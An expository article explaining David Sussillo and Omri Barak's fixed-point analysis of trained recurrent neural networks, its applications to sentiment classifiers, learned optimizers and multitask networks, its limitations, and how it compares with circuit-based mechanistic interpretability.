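# David Sussillo's fixed-point analysis of neural networks and its bearing on mechanistic interpretability

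## How fixed-point analysis works

Fixed-point analysis is a method for working out how a trained recurrent neural network does its task. A training algorithm adjusts the network's connections until its outputs match the desired ones, but it does not specify how the network should produce them, so at first nobody knows the mechanism. (John Hopfield knew the mechanism of his 1982 memory networks because he designed it by hand.) In *Opening the Black Box* (2013), David Sussillo and Omri Barak proposed treating the trained network as a dynamical system, meaning a system whose state changes over time according to a fixed rule, and starting with the points where the state stops changing.

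Sussillo is a computational neuroscientist. As a doctoral student at Columbia University, he developed FORCE learning, a way of training recurrent networks, with his supervisor Larry Abbott. They published it in 2009, when most researchers thought such training was hopeless. He was then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford and worked at Google Brain from 2014 to 2020. According to The Transmitter's profile, *David Sussillo*, he now works at Meta Reality Labs and is an adjunct professor at Stanford. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability later took up the same problem of reverse-engineering the computations inside trained neural networks.

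FORCE learning shows how opaque a trained network can be. It starts with a randomly connected network, whose activity is typically chaotic, and feeds the network's output back in as an input. Training changes only the output weights, using recursive least squares, a standard fitting method that corrects the weights after each data point. DePasquale, Cueva and colleagues (2018) explain in *full-FORCE* that, because of the feedback loop, changing the output weights also changes the effective connections between units, but only in a very restricted way. Most connections therefore keep their random starting weights, and inspecting those weights explains little. In an interview with Brady Huggett (2023), *FORCE learning and finding an out with David Sussillo*, Sussillo said he knew at once that the learning rule was less valuable than the chance to find out how the networks worked.

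### State space and fixed points

A recurrent neural network (RNN) has connections that loop back on themselves. It keeps a stored state, one number for each unit, and applies the same update to that state over and over as new input arrives. Sussillo and Barak wrote the update in continuous time. If xᵢ is the activation of unit i, then

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σₖ Jᵢₖ h(xₖ) + Σₖ Bᵢₖ uₖ

The term −xᵢ pulls each activation back toward zero. The sum with J adds up the signals from the other units, where J holds the connection strengths and h is a squashing function (tanh in their networks). The sum with B brings in the external input u. In short form, the equation is dx/dt = F(x), where F(x) gives the direction and speed at which the network moves from state x.

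The state of a network with 1,000 units is a list of 1,000 numbers, or a point in a 1,000-dimensional state space. As the network runs, the point traces a path called a trajectory. *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020), a review that Sussillo co-wrote, introduces the idea with a pendulum, whose state is two numbers, position and velocity. A steady swing forms a closed loop when position is plotted against velocity.

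The pendulum also has fixed points, states that the update leaves unchanged. One is hanging straight down at rest. If there is a little friction, every nearby swing dies away to that state, which makes it an attractor. Balancing exactly upright is a fixed point too, but the slightest nudge sends the pendulum falling. There is still a way to arrive there: push the pendulum upward at exactly the right speed and it coasts to a halt at the top. A fixed point like this, which attracts along some directions and repels along others, is a saddle point. (A fixed point that repels in every direction is a repeller.)

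Attractors are well suited to memory because the state stays there after the input ends and returns after small disturbances. Saddles are useful for selecting between attractors. A saddle with one unstable direction can draw in states from a large region along its many stable directions, then send each state to one of two attractors, depending on which side it leaves by. Fixed points can also form a continuous line, called a line attractor. Nearby states move onto the line but not along it, so a network can store a continuous quantity, such as a running total, as a position on the line.

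What makes fixed points so convenient is that F is almost linear around them. For a small displacement δ from a point x*,

F(x* + δ) = F(x*) + F′(x*)δ + terms of order δ²

At a fixed point F(x*) is zero, and for small enough δ the squared terms are negligible, which leaves F′(x*)δ. The matrix F′(x*) is the Jacobian; its entry in row i and column j gives the effect of a small change in unit j on the rate of change of unit i. Replacing F with this matrix is called linearization. It helps because linear systems behave in only a few ways. As Vyas and colleagues set out, they decay, grow, oscillate, hold steady, or combine these in different directions. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian determine which of these happens. Displacements in the corresponding direction shrink if the real part is negative, grow if it is positive, and persist if it is near zero. The imaginary part gives the rate of rotation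 in radians per unit of time. This analysis holds only near the fixed point, and linearization may not capture the behavior of a trajectory that travels far from every fixed point.

### The procedure

Sussillo told Huggett that Barak did the technical work on the optimization, and described his own part as a "culture play" that brought textbook material on nonlinear dynamics into a field that had not used it this way.

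1. Run the trained network on its task and record the trajectories.
2. Pick many states from those trajectories as starting points. This keeps the search near states that the network actually visits, and a single start would not do, because the function in the next step can have many separate minima.
3. From each start, adjust the state, leaving the connections alone, so as to minimize q(x) = ½|F(x)|². Since F(x) is the velocity of the state, q is the kinetic energy of an object of unit mass. It equals zero at fixed points and nowhere else.
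4. Sort the results. Where q is zero to within numerical tolerance, the state is a fixed point. Where it is small but not zero, the state is a slow point.
5. Compute the Jacobian at each point that the search has found.
6. Read off its eigenvalues and eigenvectors, count the unstable directions, and work out how the different regions fit together into a mechanism.

The researcher must also decide how to treat the input, since F depends on it. For tasks with brief input pulses, Sussillo and Barak omitted the input because they wanted to study the network's behaviour between pulses. For a task with a constant input, they kept the input at that constant value, and the fixed points they found existed only for that value.

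Running the network forward until it settles finds attractors, and running its equations backward in time finds repellers, but neither method finds saddles, which have both stable and unstable directions. When the network runs forward, any small error along an unstable direction grows and carries the state away from the saddle. Running it backward makes the stable directions unstable, so the state escapes along those instead. Minimizing q can find saddles because it doesn't follow the network's dynamics, and every fixed point, including a saddle, is a minimum of q.

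Many networks, including most that process text, instead update in discrete steps. A fixed point is then a state h that the update F maps to itself, and the function to minimize becomes ½|F(h, x) − h|², where x now stands for the input. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) writes the function this way. For these networks, a fixed point attracts nearby states if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian has a magnitude below one. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) applies this criterion to a recurrent image classifier.

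### An example in two dimensions

Sussillo and Barak illustrate the method on a system small enough to check by hand:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

The state stands still when both right-hand sides are zero. The right-hand side for x₂ is zero when x₂ = x₁/2, and the one for x₁ is zero when x₂ = 0 or x₁ = ±1. The fixed points are therefore (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). The Jacobian has the rows (−2x₁x₂, 1 − x₁²) and (½, −1).

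At (0, 0), the rows of the Jacobian are (0, 1) and (½, −1). Its eigenvalues solve λ² + λ − ½ = 0, so they are about 0.37 and −1.37. One is positive and the other negative, so the origin is a saddle. At (1, ½) and (−1, −½), the rows are (−1, 0) and (½, −1). Both eigenvalues are −1, so these points are attractors.

Suppose one could only run the system. A run started at (0.01, 0) ends at (1, ½), and a run started at (−0.01, 0) ends at (−1, −½). One might suspect that something between the two starts determines the outcome, but no run would come to rest there. Here q(x) = ½[(1 − x₁²)²x₂² + (x₁/2 − x₂)²], and going downhill on q from either start leads to the saddle at the origin. Sussillo and Barak similarly began several minimizations from trajectories that seemed to pass near a saddle, and two of the minimizations reached it.

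### Why slow points count

The search can end at a minimum of q that is not a fixed point. The gradient of q is the transpose of the Jacobian multiplied by the velocity F(x), and that product can be zero when the velocity is not. Such minima are common in networks with many units. Sussillo and Barak keep them because linearization can still work nearby. It requires the linear term in the expansion above to outweigh both the constant F(x*) and the squared terms. If F(x*) is small, this holds at intermediate distances from x*.

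A second small system shows what a slow point can do:

dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a)

dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

The system has two fixed points when a is negative. They merge at a = 0 and disappear when a is positive. At a = 0.3, the function q still has a local minimum at (0.5, 0.65), where both coordinates are falling at a rate of only 0.15. Sussillo and Barak call this a "ghost" of the vanished fixed points. The Jacobian there has eigenvalues of −2 and 0, so states approach it quickly along one direction and drift slowly along the other. Trajectories from a wide area pass through this slow region, which a search for exact fixed points alone would have missed.

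A network that has to remember something for 30 seconds doesn't need to remember it forever, so training doesn't push it toward a perfect fixed point. In a noisy system, a state that drifts very slowly may also be impossible to tell from one that stands still.

### Three trained networks

Sussillo and Barak then trained three networks on deliberately simple tasks, leaving open whether the method would help with harder ones. They trained the first with FORCE and the other two with Hessian-free optimization, which adjusts all the weights.

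The first network had 1,000 units and had to store three bits. Each of its three inputs carried occasional brief pulses of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse on that input, ignoring pulses on the other two. Starting from 600 states along the network's trajectories, the search found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each possible combination of the three bits. Two had four unstable directions each and served no obvious purpose. The other 16 were saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones.

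To test whether the saddles govern the switches between memories, Sussillo and Barak took the switch from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) and varied the strength of the input pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew stronger, the trajectory came closer to the saddle, until at some strength the state moved to the new memory. This is good evidence for that switch, but it is one of 24 possible single-bit switches. The evidence for the others is the layout of the fixed points and simulations that started just off each saddle. Some pairs of memories also had more than one saddle between them, which does not happen in networks designed by hand to store eight patterns.

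The sine-wave generator was a harder case for the method, because an oscillating network may never come near a fixed point. This network had 200 units and had to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, between 0.1 and 0.6 radians per second, specified by a constant input. For every input, the search found a fixed point in the middle of the loop that the oscillation traced in state space. The four slowest oscillations each had a second fixed point outside the loop. Each central point had two unstable directions, with a pair of complex eigenvalues whose imaginary part closely matched the target frequency in all 51 cases. Sussillo and Barak checked why the linear approximation held so far from the fixed points, and found that the linear term of the expansion was at least twice the size of the quadratic term on every trajectory.

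The linearization predicts how fast the network oscillates, but not the amplitude of the oscillation. A linear system with an unstable rotation would spiral outward forever, so the nonlinear part of the dynamics, which the Jacobian leaves out, must keep the amplitude at one.

The last network relied mainly on slow points. It had 100 units and received pulses with values between −1 and 1, spaced 5 to 30 seconds apart. After each pulse it had to output the average of the last two, which required holding two continuous values at once. A plane attractor, the two-dimensional version of a line attractor, could be designed to do this. Training produced an approximation to one: a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, each with two eigenvalues near zero and 98 directions of fast decay. The sheet contained only two fixed points. When Sussillo and Barak ran the network for 1,000 seconds without input,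 its state drifted slowly along the sheet in a pattern shaped by those two points, but a normal trial lasted about 30 seconds, too short for the drift to matter.

If the linearizations describe the mechanism, they should be able to replace the network. Sussillo and Barak tested this with 2,000 slow points. At each time step, their replacement found the slow point nearest to the current state and applied the linear dynamics around that point. When a new pulse arrives, the network has to store its value as the latest one and move the old latest value into the place of the one before. The mean squared error between the replacement and the real network was 0.0067 for storing the new value and 0.074 for moving the old one. Values spread evenly between −1 and 1 have a variance of about 0.33, so the replacement stored new values quite accurately but moved old ones only roughly, with an error of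 around a fifth of that variance.

They also damaged the network by adding random noise to its recurrent connections. With noise of standard deviation 0.006, the output drifted between pulses, though the average squared error stayed below 0.01. The search still found the sheet of slow points in about the same place, along with a new fixed point detached from it. The values of q had risen all over the sheet, so states that had been nearly stationary now moved, and the stored values drifted with them.

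## What the method found in networks trained on text and other tasks

Sussillo and Barak had left open whether fixed-point analysis would help with harder tasks. Six years later, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues at Google Brain and Stanford, including Sussillo, tried it on ordinary text. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), they trained recurrent networks to classify reviews as positive or negative. They used four architectures: a plain ("vanilla") RNN and three types with gates, which control how much of the old state survives each update (the LSTM, the GRU and the update-gate RNN). They trained each on three datasets: 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, 500,000 reviews from Yelp, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. A network receives a review one token (roughly a word) at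 a time, and a weighted sum of its final state, called the readout, gives the classification.

### A line attractor for sentiment

Plots of single units in a trained LSTM are hard to interpret, so the group studied the state as a whole. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in state space along which a set of states varies most. For the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance over 1,000 test reviews. Before training, the states were spread over many more dimensions. In a plot of the top two directions, the state starts near the middle. Words like "amazing" move it toward one end and words like "horrible" toward the other, while neutral words hardly move it.

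This looked like a line attractor. To check, the group started the network from states typical of the test reviews and gave it no further input. The state nearly stopped changing within a few steps. They then searched for fixed points with the input held at zero and found about 500 approximate ones for each architecture. These lay along a curve whose main direction lined up with the readout weights, so the position on the curve represents the network's current judgment of the review.

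To see how a word moves the state along the curve, take a fixed point h* and write Δh for the displacement from it. The linearized update is

Δhₜ = J_rec Δhₜ₋₁ + J_inp xₜ

J_rec is the Jacobian described earlier, and J_inp is a second Jacobian that gives the immediate effect of the input on each unit. After k more steps, a word x has left behind a displacement of (J_rec)ᵏ J_inp x. In terms of the eigenvectors of J_rec, this is

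Σₐ λₐᵏ rₐ (ℓₐᵀ J_inp x)

Each term, or mode, has an eigenvalue λₐ, a right eigenvector rₐ and a left eigenvector ℓₐ. The part in brackets is a single number that measures how strongly the word excites that mode. The effect then persists along the right eigenvector.

The left and right eigenvectors can point in different directions. Suppose a network has two units and J_rec has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0). Its slow mode has eigenvalue 1, right eigenvector (1, 0) and left eigenvector (1, 0.5). A word that pushes only the second unit by 1 gives a displacement of (0, 1). One step later the displacement is (0.5, 0), and it stays there. The left eigenvector gives the size of what remains, 0.5, and the right eigenvector gives its direction.

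In the sentiment networks, the left eigenvector of the slowest mode separated words by sentiment. The number in brackets had one sign for positive words and the opposite sign for negative words, and it was close to zero for neutral words. The right eigenvector pointed along the curve of fixed points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues concluded that in nearly all cases the network was essentially counting positive and negative words.

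### Memory and accuracy of the linear model

Counting only works if early words still have an effect at the end of the review. In the linear model, a mode's activity shrinks by a factor of |λ| at each token. Setting |λ|ᵗ equal to e^(−t/τ) gives a time constant in tokens:

τ = |1/ln|λ||

With λ = 0.999, τ is about 1,000 tokens. The average Yelp review has about 175 words, so 84% of the first word's effect (0.999¹⁷⁵) remains at the end. With λ = 0.99, τ is about 100 tokens and only 17% remains. A small change in an eigenvalue close to 1 therefore makes a large difference to memory. In the Yelp LSTM, the slowest mode had a time constant of around 1,000 tokens, and the next two had time constants of around 100. Most of the others decayed much faster.

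The group also measured how well the linear model tracked the real LSTM. At each step they took the true state, linearized around the nearest fixed point and predicted the next state. These predictions were good, with an error of about 10% of the length of the state vector. But when the linear model ran on its own predictions over a whole review, the errors built up and its trajectory drifted away from the LSTM's. It was also a much worse classifier than the LSTM. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the poor performance came from the approximation rather than from linearity itself.

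The same line attractor appeared in nearly every combination of architecture and dataset. One exception was the vanilla RNN on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation. For comparison, a bag-of-words model, which adds up one weight per word and ignores word order, scored 88.5% on IMDB, better than all four recurrent networks. On Yelp it scored 93.4%, against 95.0% to 95.8% for the gated networks. The gated networks must have been using something besides these word weights, and the group suspected phrases such as "not bad".

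### Words that change other words

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, looked for the missing mechanism for handling context in a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. Shuffling the words of each review reduced the network's accuracy by about 4%, to near that of a bag-of-words model. For each of the 10,000 most common words, they measured how much the input Jacobian changed after the network received that word. The words that produced large changes included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely". Such words push the state off the line attractor, into a region where the next words have a different effect, and the state returns over 5 to 10 tokens. Two directions held 96% of the variance in these pushes. To test whether these directions mattered, the researchers removed them from the state at every step. The network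 still counted positive and negative words but lost the effect of context, and its accuracy fell about as much as when the words were shuffled. Removing random directions made almost no difference.

This is stronger evidence than the match between eigenvectors and word meanings, because it comes from an intervention with a control. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also built the mechanism into a bag-of-words model. They added modifier words, whose influence fades with distance, and gave extra weight to the beginning and end of a review. Accuracy rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, which closed about 90% of the gap to the GRU's 95.84%.

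### More classes, and a different kind of task

With more than two classes, a line is no longer enough. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, trained gated networks to sort news articles and encyclopedia entries by topic, predict star ratings and tag emotions. For three topics, the slow points formed a triangle with one corner per topic, and words such as "football" pushed the state toward the sports corner. Four topics gave a tetrahedron. In general, N exclusive classes gave a shape with N − 1 dimensions, because only the differences between the class scores affect the choice, and N scores have N − 1 independent differences. The group confirmed this for up to ten classes in an artificial language. Star ratings gave a plane, with one direction for good or bad and another for strength of feeling. Two emotions that could occur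 together gave a square, since the network has to track each one separately. The group could predict these dimensions from how often each word appeared in each class, without looking inside the network. However, a stronger training penalty on large weights can flatten the shape, and the emotion data matched the artificial version only after the group balanced the classes. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) applies the same approach to networks that work out what a user wants from a request.

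The method was also tested outside language on learned optimizers, networks that do the job of a training algorithm by receiving the gradient of the loss for a parameter and outputting a change to that parameter. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) trained one for each of four problems, from linear regression to a digit classifier with 82,250 parameters. All four beat carefully tuned standard methods on average loss during training. Around a fixed point, each mode of the optimizer followed the rule vₖ₊₁ = βvₖ + αg, where g is the gradient and β is the size of the mode's Jacobian eigenvalue. This is momentum, a standard technique that carries part of each update over to the next. The group also found a less familiar mechanism that lowers the learning rate after a run of large gradients. Holding the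 gradient at different values moved the fixed point along an S-shaped curve, and toward the ends of the curve the optimizer responded less to further gradients. The researchers had isolated these mechanisms one at a time and said they did not yet understand how the mechanisms fit together.

### Dynamical motifs

The networks so far were each trained on one task. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024), Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo trained single networks on 15 tasks from neuroscience, with an extra input specifying which task to perform. In one task, MemoryPro, the network receives a direction on a circle, holds it through a delay and then responds in that direction. In MemoryAnti, it responds in the opposite direction. Inputs stay constant within each period of a trial, so the researchers could find the fixed points for each period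 separately. During the delay they found a ring of fixed points, and the position of the network's state on the ring stores the direction. To see whether two tasks used the same ring, they changed the input from one task's setting to the other's in 20 small steps and followed the fixed points. The ring moved smoothly from one task to the other without breaking up. They call a reusable piece of dynamics like this a dynamical motif. Networks almost ten times larger also shared motifs, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing.

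To test whether the network relied on the motifs to perform its tasks, the researchers grouped units by the task periods in which they were most active, then set the output of one group to zero (a lesion). Silencing a group associated with delayed responses harmed only the tasks with a delayed response. In the intact network, the ring rotates when it is time to respond, so that the output weights can read out the stored direction. After the lesion it barely rotated, although the fixed points of the earlier stimulus period stayed roughly where they were. Silencing a group associated with "anti" tasks left the "pro" tasks nearly unchanged. The match between units and motifs was imperfect. The cut-off for dividing units into groups was arbitrary, and two of the six lesions had to combine neighbouring groups. In networks whose units could also take negative values, the motifs were still present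 but did not correspond to particular units.

Motifs also sped up learning. A network first trained on just two tasks that together contained the needed motifs could then learn MemoryAnti by changing a single set of input weights, with all its recurrent connections frozen. Networks whose earlier training lacked the "anti" motif learned the task more slowly and less reliably.

Later work has built on these results. *Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* (2025) uses separate modules as motifs to learn new tasks quickly. *JEDI* (2026), a method for inferring dynamics from neural activity, recovered the central fixed point and approximate ring of a network trained on MemoryPro. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) tried a more automatic diagnostic on a 15-task network. The diagnostic, which is based on how sensitive the network's trajectories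 are, could locate changes caused by the inputs, but showing that two tasks share a motif would still require analyzing each task separately.

### Where the method breaks down

The search for fixed points returns a list, but it doesn't assign a point to each state the network passes through. Researchers usually take the nearest, which may be the wrong choice. In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) set out to fix both this problem and the accumulating errors of the sentiment study. They also noted that the theorem that justifies linearization does not cover fixed points with an eigenvalue of magnitude exactly one, such as those on an ideal line attractor. They reported that this had not caused much trouble in practice.

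Their solution trains a second model alongside the RNN. The second model has its own state a, and a small two-layer network, the expansion network E, chooses the point to linearize around. At each step:

1. E takes the previous state aₜ₋₁ and outputs an expansion point eₜ.
2. The model computes the RNN's two Jacobians at eₜ.
3. It applies the resulting linear update to get the next state, aₜ = eₜ + J_rec(aₜ₋₁ − eₜ) + J_inp(uₜ − u*), where uₜ is the input and u* is a reference input, usually zero.

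Training jointly penalizes the RNN's task errors, the linear model's task errors, any movement of eₜ under the RNN's update, and any distance between the two models' states. The third penalty pushes the expansion points toward fixed or slow points, and the fourth keeps the linear model close to the RNN. Once trained, E gives an expansion point for any state without a separate search.

On a three-bit memory task and a task that required adding up one of two input streams, the linear model ran through whole trials by itself. It still had a much smaller error than the standard method, which received the true state at every step. However, training the linear model and the RNN together can change the network under study. On the memory task, the co-trained RNN had a different set of fixed points from an ordinary GRU, even when Smith and colleagues started from the ordinary GRU's trained weights.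 On the adding task, the solution changed little. A researcher who wants to explain an existing network therefore can't assume that the co-trained version works the same way.

Continuously changing inputs pose another difficulty, because a fixed point exists only for a fixed input. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, a collection of test problems for models of neural activity, attributes the method's success on the 15-task networks to inputs that stay constant within each period. Driscoll and colleagues warned that the method may not capture tasks such as tracking a moving target. One can still freeze the input at each moment and find the corresponding fixed point, as with the gradients of the learned optimizers, but the network's state may not be at that point. In the image classifier of *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, the fixed point moves at every step and the state trails one step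 behind. Over 128 images, the state was on average 5.9 units from the previous fixed point and 41.4 from the current one.

Low-dimensional plots can also mislead, because a plot that captures most of a network's activity can leave out the part that produces its output. The directions in which "not" and "very" push the sentiment network do not show up in the top two principal components, and Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found them only through the input Jacobian. For *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2024), Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues trained two networks to produce the same rotating output, one starting with small output weights and the other with large ones. In the first network, the top two components were enough to reconstruct the output almost perfectly (R² = 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit). In the second, they captured almost none of it (R² =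 0.005), and a good reconstruction needed eight components, although four or five held 90% of the variance in both networks. On the two-component plot of the second network, the states for clockwise and anticlockwise outputs turned in the same direction.

A network may also solve its task without using fixed points for memory. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) first trained 40 ordinary networks to add up one of two input streams, and all of them developed the familiar line attractors. They then trained another network with a penalty whenever its activity could predict that of an ordinary one. This network solved the task with oscillations. The search still found fixed points in it, but they were unstable, and the network did not directly use them to hold the running total. Penalized networks also stored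 three bits without fixed-point attractors. Because these tasks allow other solutions, the agreement among ordinary networks reflects what standard training favors. Some of the alternative networks did better than the ordinary ones under difficult or unfamiliar conditions.

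## How the method compares with circuit analysis

Much of mechanistic interpretability starts from a network's parts rather than from its activity over time. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues set out this approach in *Zoom In* (2020) after studying InceptionV1, an image classifier in which information passes from input to output without loops. They made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks.

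### Features, circuits and superposition

In circuit analysis, a feature is a direction in the activity of one layer, meaning a weighted combination of its neurons, and often just a single neuron. For example, InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights between them. The curve detectors get their input mainly from line detectors and cruder curve detectors. The weights from a cruder detector to a later one of the same orientation form a 5 × 5 grid, one weight per position, and the strong positive weights trace out a curve. The later neuron therefore fires when the earlier one responds to pieces of a curve at positions along that curve.

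Other neurons are harder to interpret. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they make weights ambiguous. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues attributed polysemantic neurons to superposition, in which a network spreads each feature over many neurons, presumably to represent more features than it has neurons. For instance, two neurons can represent three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart, though each neuron then takes part in more than one feature. Activating one feature gives a reading of 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along each of the other two. A threshold can remove the negative readings, so the scheme works well as long as the features rarely occur together.

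### Two kinds of explanation

A circuit explanation lists components and the weights between them, whereas fixed-point analysis describes where a network's states settle, where they drift and what pushes them from one region to another. The line attractor in the sentiment networks explains how a network keeps a running total of positive and negative words, but not which units keep that total.

Both explanations draw on the same weights. In a plain RNN that updates in discrete steps, the new state is h′ = tanh(Wh + Ux + b), where W holds the recurrent weights, U the input weights and b a constant for each unit. The Jacobian with respect to the old state is

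J = diag(1 − h′²) W

The Jacobian, J, is the recurrent weight matrix with each row multiplied by the slope of tanh for that unit. A unit close to its limit of 1 or −1 has a slope near zero and hardly responds to the others, so J describes the connections that are effective in a particular state. Fixed-point analysis then decomposes J into eigenvectors, each of which may involve every unit, while circuit analysis keeps the units or features separate and follows the weights between them.

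The two methods test their explanations in similar ways. Circuit researchers commonly use ablation, which removes a component to see what breaks, and patching, which copies a component's activity from one run of the network into another. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo did something much like ablation when they removed the two directions that carry the effect of words like "not". The most demanding tests are also similar. Sussillo and Barak replaced a trained network with its linearizations and measured the error. Olah and colleagues set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their account of the circuit, and found that the result closely mimicked the original. Either test can fail if the explanation leaves out something important, so passing it is more convincing than a plausible reading of plots or weights. Neither test guarantees that the explanation is complete, and the curve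 circuit also had many smaller weights whose role the researchers did not understand.

### Do different networks learn the same solution?

If every network solved a task in its own way, explaining one would do little to explain the others. Eight months before *Zoom In*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, including Sussillo, tested whether this was true of recurrent networks in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019). They combined four architectures, two activation functions (tanh and ReLU, which sets negative values to zero), three network sizes and four strengths of penalty on large weights. They trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 random starts, giving 2,880 networks per task. Two of the three tasks, the three-bit memory and the sine-wave generator, came from the 2013 paper. In the third, the network had to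 add up one of two noisy input streams and ignore the other.

They compared the networks in two ways. One was a geometric measure of how well a linear transformation could align two networks' responses to the same inputs. The networks clustered by architecture and activation function on this measure, but it could be badly misleading. On the adding task, trained ReLU networks were on average more similar to untrained ReLU networks, which could not do the task, than to trained tanh networks.

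The other comparison used fixed points. For the memory task, the group started each network 100 times from just beside each fixed point and recorded which fixed point it moved to. This gave a graph of the fixed points and the routes between them, and the graphs were very similar across architectures. On the sine-wave task, every architecture had one fixed point per frequency, each with a mildly unstable rotation at about the target frequency. On the adding task, all the architectures had approximate line attractors, but the arrangement of the fixed points varied with the activation function. Plain RNNs held the total in a single mode with an eigenvalue of 1, whereas gated networks spread it over many modes with eigenvalues near 1.

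The agreement on the memory task is partly a result of how the networks were compared. The comparison requires networks with equal numbers of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded those with an unusual number. These were less than 10% of the population but may well have been the most different. The training method may matter too. The typical network in their study had saddles with one, two or three unstable directions, while the memory network that Sussillo and Barak trained with FORCE had saddles with one or four.

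The universality claim in *Zoom In* is about features and circuits, which are parts of a network. Its best example was the curve detector, which Olah and colleagues found in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully. The population study gives a reason to keep this claim separate from claims about dynamics, because networks with the same arrangement of fixed points can represent their inputs quite differently.

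Later work on recurrent networks gives mixed evidence. Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann (2023), in *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained RNNs to take in a sequence of binary vectors and then continue it by a fixed linear rule. They predicted a circuit with a row of memory slots in the network's state. At each step, the content of every slot moves along by one, and the network writes a newly computed vector into the last slot. To test this, they compared the eigenvalues of the predicted and learned recurrent weights across four tasks, two network sizes and three strengths of weight penalty, with 20 random starts. The comparison was possible in 12 of the 24 settings, where the angles of the eigenvalues differed by about 0.01 radians or less on average. In the other 12, the learned matrix had a different rank (number of independent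 directions) from the predicted one. In 11 of these, the networks had learned the task poorly, with accuracies of 93% or lower. The remaining one reached 97%, and Karuvally and colleagues think its 64 units were too few for separate slots, so it stored them in superposition.

Qian and Pehlevan, however, added a training penalty that pushed networks away from the usual solution, and those networks learned the same kinds of task without line attractors or fixed-point memories. Their results do not contradict the population study, because ordinary training lacks that penalty.

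### Modular addition in a transformer and an RNN

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock, so with a modulus of 113, 100 plus 50 is 37. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small one-layer transformer had learned to do this with trigonometry. They used the finding to track the network through "grokking", in which a network first fits its training examples but fails on new ones, then much later succeeds on those too. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) looked for the same algorithm in an RNN.

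The algorithm turns each number into an angle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let ω = 2πk/113 and represent a by cos ωa and sin ωa. The network then needs the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb

sin ω(a + b) = sin ωa cos ωb + cos ωa sin ωb

It can use these to give every possible answer c the score cos ω(a + b − c), which is 1 for the correct answer and less for all others. With a single frequency, the best wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, so the margin is tiny. But the best wrong answers differ between frequencies, so adding the scores from several frequencies widens the margin.

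Rangamani trained a plain RNN with 256 tanh units on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers a and b. The network received a, then b, then an equals sign, and had to output the sum. After about 4,000 passes through the training data, it made essentially no errors on the other 70%. Rangamani then took the Fourier transform of the input weights, the output weights and the state at each step, which breaks each down into frequencies. The same six frequencies (6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54) dominated in all of them. The output weights had 12 important directions, which formed six pairs with one frequency each, as one would expect if each pair holds a cosine and a sine. When Rangamani projected the final state onto these directions, it matched a combination of cos ω(a + b) and sin ω(a + b) with relative errors between 0.3% and 1.7%.

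The pairs made ablation simple. Removing any one frequency from the output weights left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Removing them one after another gave a different picture:

| Frequencies remaining | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 15, 20, 29, 54, 6 | 100% |
| 15, 20, 54, 6 | 100% |
| 15, 20, 6 | 87.3% |
| 15, 20 | 28.3% |
| 20 | 6.2% |
| none | 0.9% (chance) |

Someone who removed only one frequency at a time might have concluded that none mattered. The last rows fit the arithmetic above, because one frequency leaves almost no margin for error. Other training runs used six to eight frequencies.

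This is good evidence that the output depends on the Fourier terms, but weaker evidence of how the recurrent step produces them. Rangamani found no clean match between directions and frequencies in the recurrent and input weights, and removing one frequency from those weights also weakened others. The formulas above require products such as cos ωa cos ωb, and Rangamani does not trace how the tanh units compute them.

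Searching for fixed points would probably have contributed little. The network stops after three updates, so it does not have to hold a state constant, and any fixed points that exist with the equals sign as a constant input might be far from the states the network visits. Linearizing around one point would not give the algorithm either. In cos ω(a + b), the effect of changing b depends on a, but a linear model adds the contributions of a and b, so changing b has the same effect whatever a is.

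The Jacobians could still help with the missing step. When b arrives, its immediate effect on the state is diag(1 − h′²)U, and h′ depends on a. Measuring how this matrix changes with a would show how the first number alters the network's response to the second. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo used the same measurement to see how "not" changes the effect of the next word.

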